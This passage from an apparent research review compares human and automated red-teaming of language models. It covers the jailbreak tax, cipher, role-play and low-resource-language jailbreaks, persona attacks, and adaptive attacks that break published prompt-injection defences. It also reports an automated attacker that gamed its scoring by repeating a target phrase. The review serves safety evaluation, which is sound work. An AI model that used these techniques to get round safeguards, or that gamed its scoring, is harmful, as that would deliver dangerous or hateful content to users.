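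The success of the Arena's former top performer, the lawyer from Melbourne, also suggests that a technical background isn't essential for getting past a safeguard. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that simple methods often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals. In one Microsoft test, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the tester put the instructions in a picture.

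However, craft and subject knowledge aren't always separate. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 fake login pages that had probably been altered to fool an automated detector. The tricks were simple, such as cropping or stretching a logo, but they relied on knowledge of phishing. Rewording a dangerous question until it looks innocent relies on subject knowledge in a similar way. A biologist knows which neutral technical terms preserve the dangerous meaning and which make the question harmless.

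### Recruiting for subject knowledge

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for outside specialists. OpenAI chooses testers based on what it expects a new model to be able to do. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. It gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Scientists also assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments, and where they fell short.

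Specialists in these campaigns often help decide what to ask. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities, and the outside experts narrow or widen them. The suggested questions for science go beyond whether the model will answer, to whether its answer makes a harmful task faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less expertise. To judge that, a tester has to know how people do the task now.

One practitioner in China, interviewed by Ren and colleagues, similarly thinks that experts from each field have to supply the first test problems for automated tools, because a tool has nothing to build on in a field where no examples exist. This is an opinion from one interview, but it is plausible that a general-purpose attacker would miss an unfamiliar danger.

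The stronger argument for subject knowledge is that red teams need it to judge a model's answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models were less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons than at judging simpler content. In several operations, Microsoft's red team had to bring in specialists because neither its own members nor a language model could assess the answers. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since judging the answers of more capable models will require more knowledge.

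Specialists don't always have to jailbreak a model to test it. OpenAI sometimes gives testers an early version without safety measures, so a biologist can examine its knowledge of biology without first learning to get around refusals. But according to Ahmad and colleagues, these versions can be harder to use and less helpful than the finished product, so a test may miss some of what the final model can do.

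Some programmes accept either kind of expertise. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, is open to people with a background in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. Accepting either makes sense here because OpenAI sets the questions, so applicants don't have to work out for themselves which biological questions are dangerous.

### Why a break can be worthless

A judge without subject knowledge can overrate a jailbreak, as happened with the almost innocent rewordings that scored well in Anthropic's bounty. The grader compared each answer with a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers. In one published comparison, two such submissions scored 5 and 8 out of 12, against 10 for an unguarded answer. But the attackers had largely obtained ordinary laboratory procedure, which earned points for the many technical terms it shared with the dangerous version. Sharma and colleagues found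 this by reading the reports themselves, and concluded that many such answers would be little use to someone trying to cause harm.

An answer can also be accurate and on topic but add nothing to what a search engine would find. Recognising this takes some knowledge of the published literature, and a grader that looks only for harmful content will miss it.

Errors are harder to deal with, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often jailbreaking makes a model's answers worse. The researchers didn't need weapons experts because they used questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems, and harder problems from maths competitions. They made models treat these questions as forbidden, attacked the models, and checked whether the answers were still right.

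The researchers created the refusals in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell some models to refuse the topic, and trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training, rewriting math problems about everyday objects to be about bombs or drugs. Because odd wording might cause mistakes, they also made a comparison set that changed the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions.

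The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy. One of these was filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers, though on the biosecurity questions it got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. PAIR, the automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompts, was at the other extreme and reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by up to 91%. The model normally solved 94% of those problems, so a drop that large would leave it solving only about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers to over 99% of the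 questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

In one example, a jailbroken model was asked how much more one drug courier would earn than another after 20 shipments. It explained its reasoning in detail and answered 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20. Most readers could check that arithmetic but not a chemical procedure.

How often an attack succeeded was not clearly related to how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore place a nearly useless method above a useful one. The attacks caused the losses in accuracy, not the refusal training, since simply overriding the system prompt restored the model's normal accuracy.

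These attacks were mostly automated, and PAIR's rewriting may do more damage than a careful person would. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model to change only the text around the question, but it may not always have done so. The 91% is better read as a warning about what can happen than as an estimate for human jailbreaks.

### The tax on stronger models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, largely from people, including 20 from Anthropic's bug bounty or professional red-teaming organisations. They applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared the models' accuracy with and without the jailbreak.

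When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length before answering, and one automated attack reduced its accuracy by just 2%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any attack.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the later test, 19 hid the question in a cipher, which weak models often couldn't decode. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, reduced the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. A person attacking a strong model in plain language can therefore expect answers nearly as good as the model's normal ones.

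Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project. Suppose a model normally gets each step right 90% of the time, and a project has ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten right is about 35% without a jailbreak. It falls to 16% if the jailbreak reduces accuracy on each step by 7.7%, and to 0.6% if the reduction is 33.1%. An expert who could spot and repair the wrong steps would do much better. The jailbreak tax therefore hurts people who lack subject knowledge the most, and the improvement in models helps them the most.

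The averages may be a little too favourable to such people. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of phrasing the questions under each jailbreak and reported the best result, which they could identify because they had the answers. An attacker who can't check the answers wouldn't know which phrasing worked best.

Other limits make the results harder to apply to real misuse. The jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that took more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the test that needed the most and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a task that required many actions, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Picking the right option from a list is also easier than writing a procedure that works. And most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so attackers can't use many of the retained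 abilities in practice.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to degrade dangerous answers. That seems right for the strongest models. It also weakens the comforting argument that amateurs might jailbreak a model but would get useless answers.

### How mixed teams divide the work

Organisations have divided the three jobs in quite different ways.

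| Project | Who chose what to ask | Who attacked | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Listen To Me* | the researchers | 92 recruits | trained annotators |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty | Anthropic | selected jailbreakers | a model with a list of points, then staff for some reports |
| OpenAI's external red-teaming | staff first, then outside experts | outside experts and other testers | the testers rate the risk, staff apply company policy |
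| Microsoft's red team | the red team | the red team | the red team or a model, with specialists for technical topics |

Specialists can also pass on some of their judgement in writing. Microsoft's red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing chatbots that talk to people in distress. The guidelines describe situations to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and explain how each kind of harm could affect the user. A tester with no clinical training can then recognise many bad replies. Unusual cases will probably still need a clinician, since guidelines cover only what their writers thought of.

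Mixed teams plausibly have an advantage, but Ahmad et al. and Bullwinkel et al. assert this from experience. Neither paper compares a mixed team with one made up only of jailbreakers or only of specialists on the same task. Feffer et al. found that red-teaming exercises range from those open to anyone to those that use licensed professionals, but they kept expertise constant in their own simulations, so they didn't test its effect.

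A fair comparison would be hard to arrange. A jailbreaker paired with a chemist has twice the working time of either alone, so the pair would have to compete against a pair of jailbreakers and a pair of chemists. All the teams would need equal pay, whereas in practice a bounty pays for results and a research study may offer only a gift card. Independent chemists would have to judge the answers without knowing which team produced them. Otherwise, the teams with a chemist might look better only because they knew what the judges wanted.

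Dividing the work also makes the answers harder to judge. If a chemist finds a mistake in a jailbroken answer, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, or the jailbreak may have interfered with its answer. In the second case, a better jailbreak could produce the correct answer. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. The chemist could then put the same question to both versions to see which explanation was right.

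## Languages, cultures and backgrounds of red-teamers

A red-teamer who speaks isiZulu, grew up in Manila or has faced a particular prejudice may notice things that a chemist or a security engineer would miss. People who recommend varied red teams for this reason often treat two claims as one: that such a team breaks models more often, and that it finds different failures.

Red-teamers from more varied backgrounds could find more kinds of failure without succeeding more often, or the reverse. For example, a team in London might succeed in 60% of its attempts but get only illegal advice and ordinary insults, while a team spread over ten countries might succeed in 30% and find a dozen kinds of failure, including slurs that exist in only one language.

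Published red-teaming research measures how often attacks succeed much more than how varied they are. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and only 11 measured the variety of attacks.

### How to measure coverage

Coverage is the range of harms, topics, languages and tactics in a set of attacks. The most obvious way to measure it is to count topics. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with up to 4,000 conversations from each of four collections. A program turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters. Reviewers then named each cluster.

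The Kish formula, used earlier for the effective number of attackers, can also measure how concentrated the topics are. It converts the published topic counts into the number of equally common topics that would have the same concentration.

| Collection | Most common topic | Share of conversations | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | AI training and refusals | 18% | 10.3 |
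| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 8.3 |
| STAR, 2024 | gender and race bias | 25% | 7.4 |
| Chats that real users flagged | advice and recommendations | 30% | 7.3 |

STAR's organisers told people what to attack, with an emphasis on hate speech and stereotypes, so they intended some concentration. But the figures don't fit their conclusion that open-ended instructions give no broader coverage than detailed ones, since DEF CON's visitors had looser instructions and spread their attacks more widely.

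A different set of clusters could change this ranking. The clusters also partly reflect the target models, because the program processed the replies along with the attacks. A cluster of refusals, for example, may reveal little about what the attacker was trying to do. A collection can also cover many topics but miss the ones that matter to users. About 13% of the flagged chats concerned images or software, but STAR had none of these because its participants couldn't upload files.

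Another measure is the average distance between prompt embeddings, which needs no list of topics. Its weakness is that it depends on wording and style. A request for help with tax fraud written as a sonnet may be far from the same request written as a memo, even if both exploit the same flaw. Two prompts that differ only in the name of an ethnic group may be very close, even if the model produces insults about only one of the groups.

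Counting the harms that only one group found comes closest to testing whether a varied team finds different harms, but many will be unique to one group by chance alone. If each person has a 5% chance of finding a rare harm, a group of 20 will miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With two identical groups of 20, exactly one will find it 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). An organiser could estimate the effect of chance by shuffling people between the groups at random and counting how many harms are still unique to one group.

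### Jailbreaks in four African languages

Using an unusual language once clearly helped attackers. In 2023, researchers who sent GPT-3.5 Turbo single harmful prompts in Kiswahili got harmful answers 83% of the time. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tried prompts from the same collection on seven newer models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, which each make up a tiny share of the text on the web. Single translated prompts mostly failed, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time.

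Whole conversations worked far better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 successful conversations from the collection that Li and colleagues' testers had produced, translated the attacker's messages with Google Translate, and sent them to the models in order. They also asked people fluent in each language to improve the opening message and continue the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the replies. Here, each conversation counts as one attempt.

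| Language | Fixed messages, machine-translated | Human attackers | Range between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% to 93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7% to 91.0% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | one person |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2% to 78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7% to 74.1% |

Marx and Dunaiski report that human attackers raised the overall jailbreak rate from 59.8% with automated attacks to 75.8%. But the 59.8% is the simple average of the five languages, and the same average for human attackers is 72.1%, so the comparable gain is about 12 points, not 16. The automated and human results also seem to cover different models. The automated percentages match whole numbers of jailbreaks out of 385, or 55 conversations with each of seven models, whereas people attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok. It's unclear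 whether this favoured the human or the automated results, because people didn't attack Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hardest model to break, or DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, two of the easiest.

The English results are hard to reconcile with Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. People gained 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve, and only 12 or 13 in isiZulu and isiXhosa. If adapting to the model's replies helps equally in every language, better translation explains perhaps five of the 20 points gained in Afrikaans and none of the gain in the other languages.

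That subtraction is rough, because adapting may be harder in a language the model handles badly. Another difference, which affects every language, is that the human attackers decided for themselves whether their conversations had ended in harm. This could have raised their rates.

Success was higher in languages that Google Translate handled better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, which is evidence that translation quality matters. But isiZulu and isiXhosa are also the languages with the least text online, so the models are probably worse at them, which even a perfect translation can't fix. Prompts in both languages got more nonsensical and irrelevant answers. To separate the explanations, researchers could replay expert translations without adapting them, and have people adapt their attacks while a machine does all the translating.

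The Kiswahili result is too imprecise to show that people add nothing in that language. One translator held 30 conversations, of which 19 succeeded, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way, which is more than the gain in isiZulu or isiXhosa. That margin also leaves out differences between people, which were large. The best isiZulu speaker succeeded almost three times as often as the worst, who did worse than the fixed messages, so recruiting a native speaker doesn't guarantee better results than using fixed messages.

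The study's success rates are evidence against the simple argument that recruiting attackers who speak a wider range of languages produces more jailbreaks. Human attackers succeeded about equally often in English and Afrikaans, and far less often in the other three languages. An organiser who wanted as many jailbreaks as possible from these models would have hired more English speakers.

### Harms that depend on local knowledge

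The case for varied red-teamers is stronger when the harm is local. In 2024, the research lab of the AI company Cohere published a set of harmful prompts called Aya Red-teaming. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) describes how paid native speakers of eight languages wrote the 7,419 prompts. The writers labelled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it and "local" if recognising it took knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not get an education. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the school system has left out, and someone who doesn't know that might read the prompt as a question about an unfamiliar institution.

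About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These shares are weak evidence of which countries have more local harms, because the writers chose both the prompts and the labels. The prompts extend the range of things to test, but they don't measure anyone's skill at getting past a refusal, because they are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak attached.

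Local prompts were useful beyond their own cultures. When Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model only on examples derived from local harms, its harmful answers to global prompts fell by 77.8%, more than when they trained it only on global harms. Models may learn something general from specific cases, though this is one result with a fairly small model.

Singapore's government tried a similar idea as a live event in late 2024, when its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that audits AI systems. IMDA (2025) argued that most testing covers universal risks and neglects non-Western contexts. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

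According to a University of Tokyo report (2024), teams at the in-person event had a day of training, including an hour on how to label answers. The next day they spent two hours looking for cultural bias in English, then two hours working in both English and their own language. Having the same people attack in both languages is a good way to separate the effect of language from that of personal skill. But everyone did the English round first, so any increase in successful attacks in the later round could come from practice.

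The models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay, according to a newspaper report on Magzter. No team of Americans with good translators took part, so the results don't show that such a team would have missed these failures.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later edition of the challenge, in which over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested instead whether applications leaked data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, the reverse of the pattern in the African study. The two results are compatible because a leak needs only one lapse, and an application's filters may not recognise a request in local slang, while a long harmful answer also requires the model to write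 the language well.

### Attacking stereotypes about one's own group

STAR directly tested whether people are better than outsiders at getting a model to express prejudice against their own group. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed model, averaging 16 turns each. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining random choices, such as the rule to break, how aggressive to be and which race or gender to target. Members of the targeted group were supposed to carry out half of the attacks concerning that group, and outsiders the other half.

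In STAR, members of the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. Counting any broken rule, members succeeded in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Members may still have a modest advantage, but STAR gives no good reason to expect that they break models more often. The instructions may have narrowed the gap by telling outsiders which group to target. All the participants also lived in the United States and wrote in English, and most outsiders there have probably heard the common stereotypes.

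The random combinations revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour, even though it was no more likely to do so about one race or one gender than another. Testers who examined race and gender separately would have missed this, whatever their own background.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what insiders do. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates face prejudice in hiring and dating. Twenty students and graduates of such universities spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts, which averaged nearly seven conversational turns. They judged that 52 attempts (63%) succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear.

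Many participants based attacks on their own experiences. A private tutor who had learned that parents in some districts only want tutors from prestigious universities asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent gossiping after an interview. Participants also asked further about whatever hurt them. Someone without that background might not think of the tutoring scenario or know which remark to pursue.

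The study can't show how much this helped, because no outsiders did the same task and the researchers supplied sample tactics. Pushing a conversation to become more aggressive succeeded in all nine attempts, but participants probably tried this mainly when the chatbot was already cooperating. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes (r = 0.49), but this may only mean they counted more answers as harmful.

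The work was demanding. On scales from 1 to 10, participants rated their effort at 8.4, the mental demand at 7.0 and their frustration at 5.8. Their distress rose sharply during the session, by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Afterward, they were more conscious of the stigma and thought others saw their group less favorably, but their personal self-esteem held steady.

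Successful attacks caused some of the harm to participants. One felt hurt by the chatbot's answers but also proud of getting them. Another said of its prejudice that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people. Several began to wonder whether other people secretly thought the same. Refusals could be comforting, but one participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to call him inferior.

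Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and wanted to do it again, and 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short. They liked the rare chance to discuss the prejudice openly, learned to distrust a chatbot's confident tone, and felt they were protecting others like them. Nobody followed up with them, so it isn't known whether the benefits or the harms lasted. There was also no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the distress came from attacking their own identity and how much from reading abuse, which strains other red-teamers too.

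### Pay and consent

The people best able to find this kind of harm are also those it hurts most, so fair terms matter more than in an ordinary contest. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early. STAR paid by the hour, at or above the local living wage. The main problem with paying for each successful jailbreak is that a person in distress loses money by stopping, and both arrangements avoid this.

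Hourly pay still doesn't compensate red-teamers for their lived experience, although companies pay doctors more than general testers for what they know. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should also reflect participants' experience and emotional effort, but they don't say by how much. However, higher pay makes it harder for people who need the money to refuse painful work.

Consent is difficult because few people can predict how they will react. Kim and colleagues warned applicants in the advertisement and explained the risks again just before the session. They also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, and staff trained in counselling watched for distress. Five of the 20 participants still reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. A company that skipped the screening should expect worse reactions, since the screening had removed people at higher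 risk.

The researchers also suggest counting a good answer from the chatbot as an achievement, so that participants aren't rewarded only for drawing out insults. This could make the work less grim and would give developers examples of refusals that the affected people find respectful. It could also make the success rate harder to interpret unless the organiser counts good answers and insults separately.

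### Who decides what is harmful

In STAR, a person's background made a clearer difference when they judged conversations than when they attacked the model. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. The organisers normally chose raters from the group that the attack targeted, but also collected some ratings from people outside it for comparison.

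Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Weidinger and colleagues report overall rates of 45% and 30% in their text, but 45% and 39% in their table. Even 39% looks too low, since outsiders flagged 41% of cases under each rule. The real gap is probably only four or five points.

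Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more willing to excuse an answer that included a disclaimer. Outsiders were not simply more lenient, however, because they more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement.

A varied panel therefore changes the measured success rate even if the attacks and the model stay the same. If a fraction s of the ratings come from group members, then

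measured success rate = s × members' rate + (1 − s) × outsiders' rate

With STAR's hate speech figures, the rate is 41% with no members on the panel, 45.5% when they give half the ratings and 50% when they give all of them. A developer could appear to have improved its model by nearly a fifth just by changing the judges. Similarly, a team that brings in new attackers and new judges at once can't tell which change raised its success rate.

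People disagree about whose judgement should count. Weidinger and colleagues prefer members of the affected group, who are more likely to recognise a coded insult and have more at stake. Judges also need relevant knowledge, as they do with technical answers. Wan and colleagues found while labelling answers that a person may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

However, raters who flag more answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent standard for what is offensive. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Agreement between STAR's raters was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect). Some of their disagreements were about the rules, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, and choosing different raters won't settle those.

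A panel can be more useful if the organiser reports each group's ratings separately. An average of 45% could mean that everyone found the model equally offensive, or that one group found it intolerable and the rest noticed nothing. A developer would need to respond differently in each case. Collecting ratings from each group takes a lot of work, and STAR's participants already spent about as many hours judging conversations (1,622) as attacking the model (1,614).

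### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Recruiting red-teamers from many backgrounds is slow, and the work can harm them, so a language model that could simulate those backgrounds would be useful. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Persona Teaming*, using a fully automated predecessor of the persona tool that professional red-teamers later tried. An attacker model rewrote every prompt in character, either as an expert at manipulation, such as a political strategist, or as an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor.

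The researchers added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program that varies prompts by type of harm and style of attack. Each version generated 2,000 prompts, each counted as one attempt. The diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| with a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
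| with a "historical revisionist" | 28% | 0.51 |
| with a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| with a yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| with many generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| with many generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The persona that succeeded most often also made the prompts more alike, and the ordinary users who gave the most variety succeeded only slightly more often than the original program. As with real teams, success and coverage came from different choices. The historical revisionist probably did well because it kept setting requests in the past, a tactic that already worked on this model and has little to do with anyone's background.

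The variety may also be shallow. Among the most distinctive terms in the mother's successful prompts were "homemade" and "mom discreetly", which sound more like a caricature of a mother than a mother's point of view. Such words raise a prompt's diversity score even if the prompt exposes a familiar weakness. Deng and colleagues warn that their personas can be quite stereotypical and are "still far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise and lived experience". They did not design the method to imitate what real people with those backgrounds would try.

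An attacker model that uses a stereotyped persona to look for stereotypes is likely to miss experiences that people seldom write down, because it learned about yoga instructors and mothers largely from what others have written. Kim and colleagues' participants said they rarely had a safe place to discuss their own experiences.

Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the simulated attacks, answer them and decide which answers were unsafe, so a form of prejudice that it failed to recognise could have gone unnoticed at all three stages. They acknowledge that a model may be a poor judge of bias against marginalised groups. They did not have people from the simulated backgrounds write or rate prompts for comparison, so their results show that personas can vary an automated attack, but do not show that the personas find the problems those people would have found.

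## Human and automated attacks compared on success and cost

An automated attack can be a short script that sends hundreds of variations on one prompt, or an attacker model that reads each reply and writes the next message. It is hard to say whether such programs outperform people, because a program usually gets far more attempts and a person had to write it.

### People with and without scripts

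Users of Crucible, the public puzzle site, could work by hand or with a script, for which the site supplied sample code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* compares the two approaches, again counting each user's work on a challenge as one case.

| How the user worked on the challenge | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Only by hand | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
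| of these, only automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| of these, partly by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, where a session is a run of attempts with no gap longer than five minutes. The figures fit Crucible's recorded total of 214,271 attempts almost perfectly if they are read as averages per user-challenge pair, because 347 automated pairs × 472.5 plus 6,280 manual pairs × 8.0 is about 214,200. They can't be averages per session, because Crucible had 868 automated sessions, and 472.5 attempts in each would make about 410,000, almost twice the recorded total.

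On that reading, users with automation made 59 times as many attempts at a challenge as people working by hand, and solved it about one and a half times as often. They needed roughly 680 attempts for each challenge solved, compared with 17 by hand. This inefficiency hardly matters if attempts are nearly free.

Persistence also affected how the researchers labelled the sessions. They counted any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, and any session of more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. Someone who sent three messages and left therefore counts as a failed manual attempt. For less obvious cases the researchers used a trained classifier and two language models, which disagreed a good deal, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identifying 881.

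The mix of challenges explains very little of the gap in success rates, although the paper suggests that automation looks good partly because people use it on harder challenges, where it helps most. A rough calculation from the paper's rates for each challenge suggests that the people working by hand would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix as the automated group. Automation also had the higher rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often with only a few users.

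That leaves differences between the people who write scripts and those who don't. Someone who can write a script probably knows more about security, and someone who bothers to write one has decided to keep going. To separate these differences from the effect of the script itself, an organiser would have to give scripts to randomly chosen users.

The researchers recommend finding a promising idea by hand and then using a script to try variations. The advice is sensible, but their data don't directly support it, since users who mixed the two methods did worse than those who only automated. Many who mixed methods may have turned to a script after getting stuck, in which case they had harder problems to begin with.

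Manual work was faster when it succeeded. The paper reports that it was 5.2 times faster, but its median solving times of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand give a ratio of 7.7. The paper is also inconsistent about one database challenge, for which the text compares 82 minutes with automation to 167 minutes by hand, but the results table lists no manual solutions.

Even a correct ratio would be weak evidence that people are quicker than automated attacks. People have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they have just solved by hand in two minutes, so the easy cases end up in the manual group.

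### Twelve defences, one search program and 500 people

Crucible's users chose their own methods and challenges. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and a program more fairly by giving them some of the same tasks. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly wanted to show that developers test their defences too gently, often with a fixed collection of old attacks or a general attack program that nobody has adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes its method to suit the defence.

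They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the rest |
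| A hidden check for changed behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

Each attack repeats four steps: propose text, score the result, select the best attempts and update the method. The researchers found that attacks using a model's internals were unreliable, and ran one only on RPO. For several defences, they used reinforcement learning. An attacker model made five attempts at a task in each of 32 separate sessions and received a score after each attempt. Training then adjusted the model towards the attempts that had scored well.

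For tasks involving agents, the automated attack was a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scored each new version from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied set of the highest-scoring versions and could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

Automated attackers can win by exploiting the scoring, as human contestants do. In one test, the attacker had to make the target print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its prompt, which raised the score without revealing much about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

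The human attackers came from an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote hidden text for an agent to read in a simulated workplace, watched what the agent did, and tried again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus one point per token in the text. The shortest attack on a challenge won $200, and the overall winner got $8,000. Contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

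The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | less than the program |

In about nine scenarios, at least one person succeeded where the program failed. In the wider automated tests, the program was least successful against GPT-5 Mini and the PIGuard filter, and it broke only 49% of scenarios that combined them. More queries might not have helped much, since it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, possibly because it had no new approaches left. It used codes, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

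The 100% human success rate combines the best efforts of up to several hundred people, while the program had one run at each scenario. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs would have broken 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). If the program had failed on the same nine every time, extra runs would have added nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect several runs to help significantly, because results varied a lot from run to run.

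The comparison with individuals is fairer but includes only three people. The best of them beat the program by about two scenarios, and people divided their effort unevenly. These results support using a crowd to find what a program misses, but they don't show that a typical contestant is better than the program.

Some of the human results are also puzzling. Nasr and colleagues say that contestants beat every challenge, but three of the defended challenges have a listed success rate of 0.0%. One success would round to 0.0% only if a challenge had more than 2,000 submissions. In 17 of 30 comparisons, contestants had a higher success rate per submission with a defence than without one. Defences are unlikely to make a model that much weaker so often. A better explanation is that contestants improved with practice or that different people attacked each version, and either would make the success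 rate per submission a poor measure of the defence.

For jailbreaks, the clearest change since 2024 is in results against Circuit Breakers, the defence called RR in Scale AI's experiment. In that experiment, people succeeded on 51.7% of requests and the best automated attack on 5.4%. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker later reached 100% on the same public test set, though the exact requests and the judging may have differed. Much of the human advantage in 2024 may have come from weak automated attacks.

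### The capability gap

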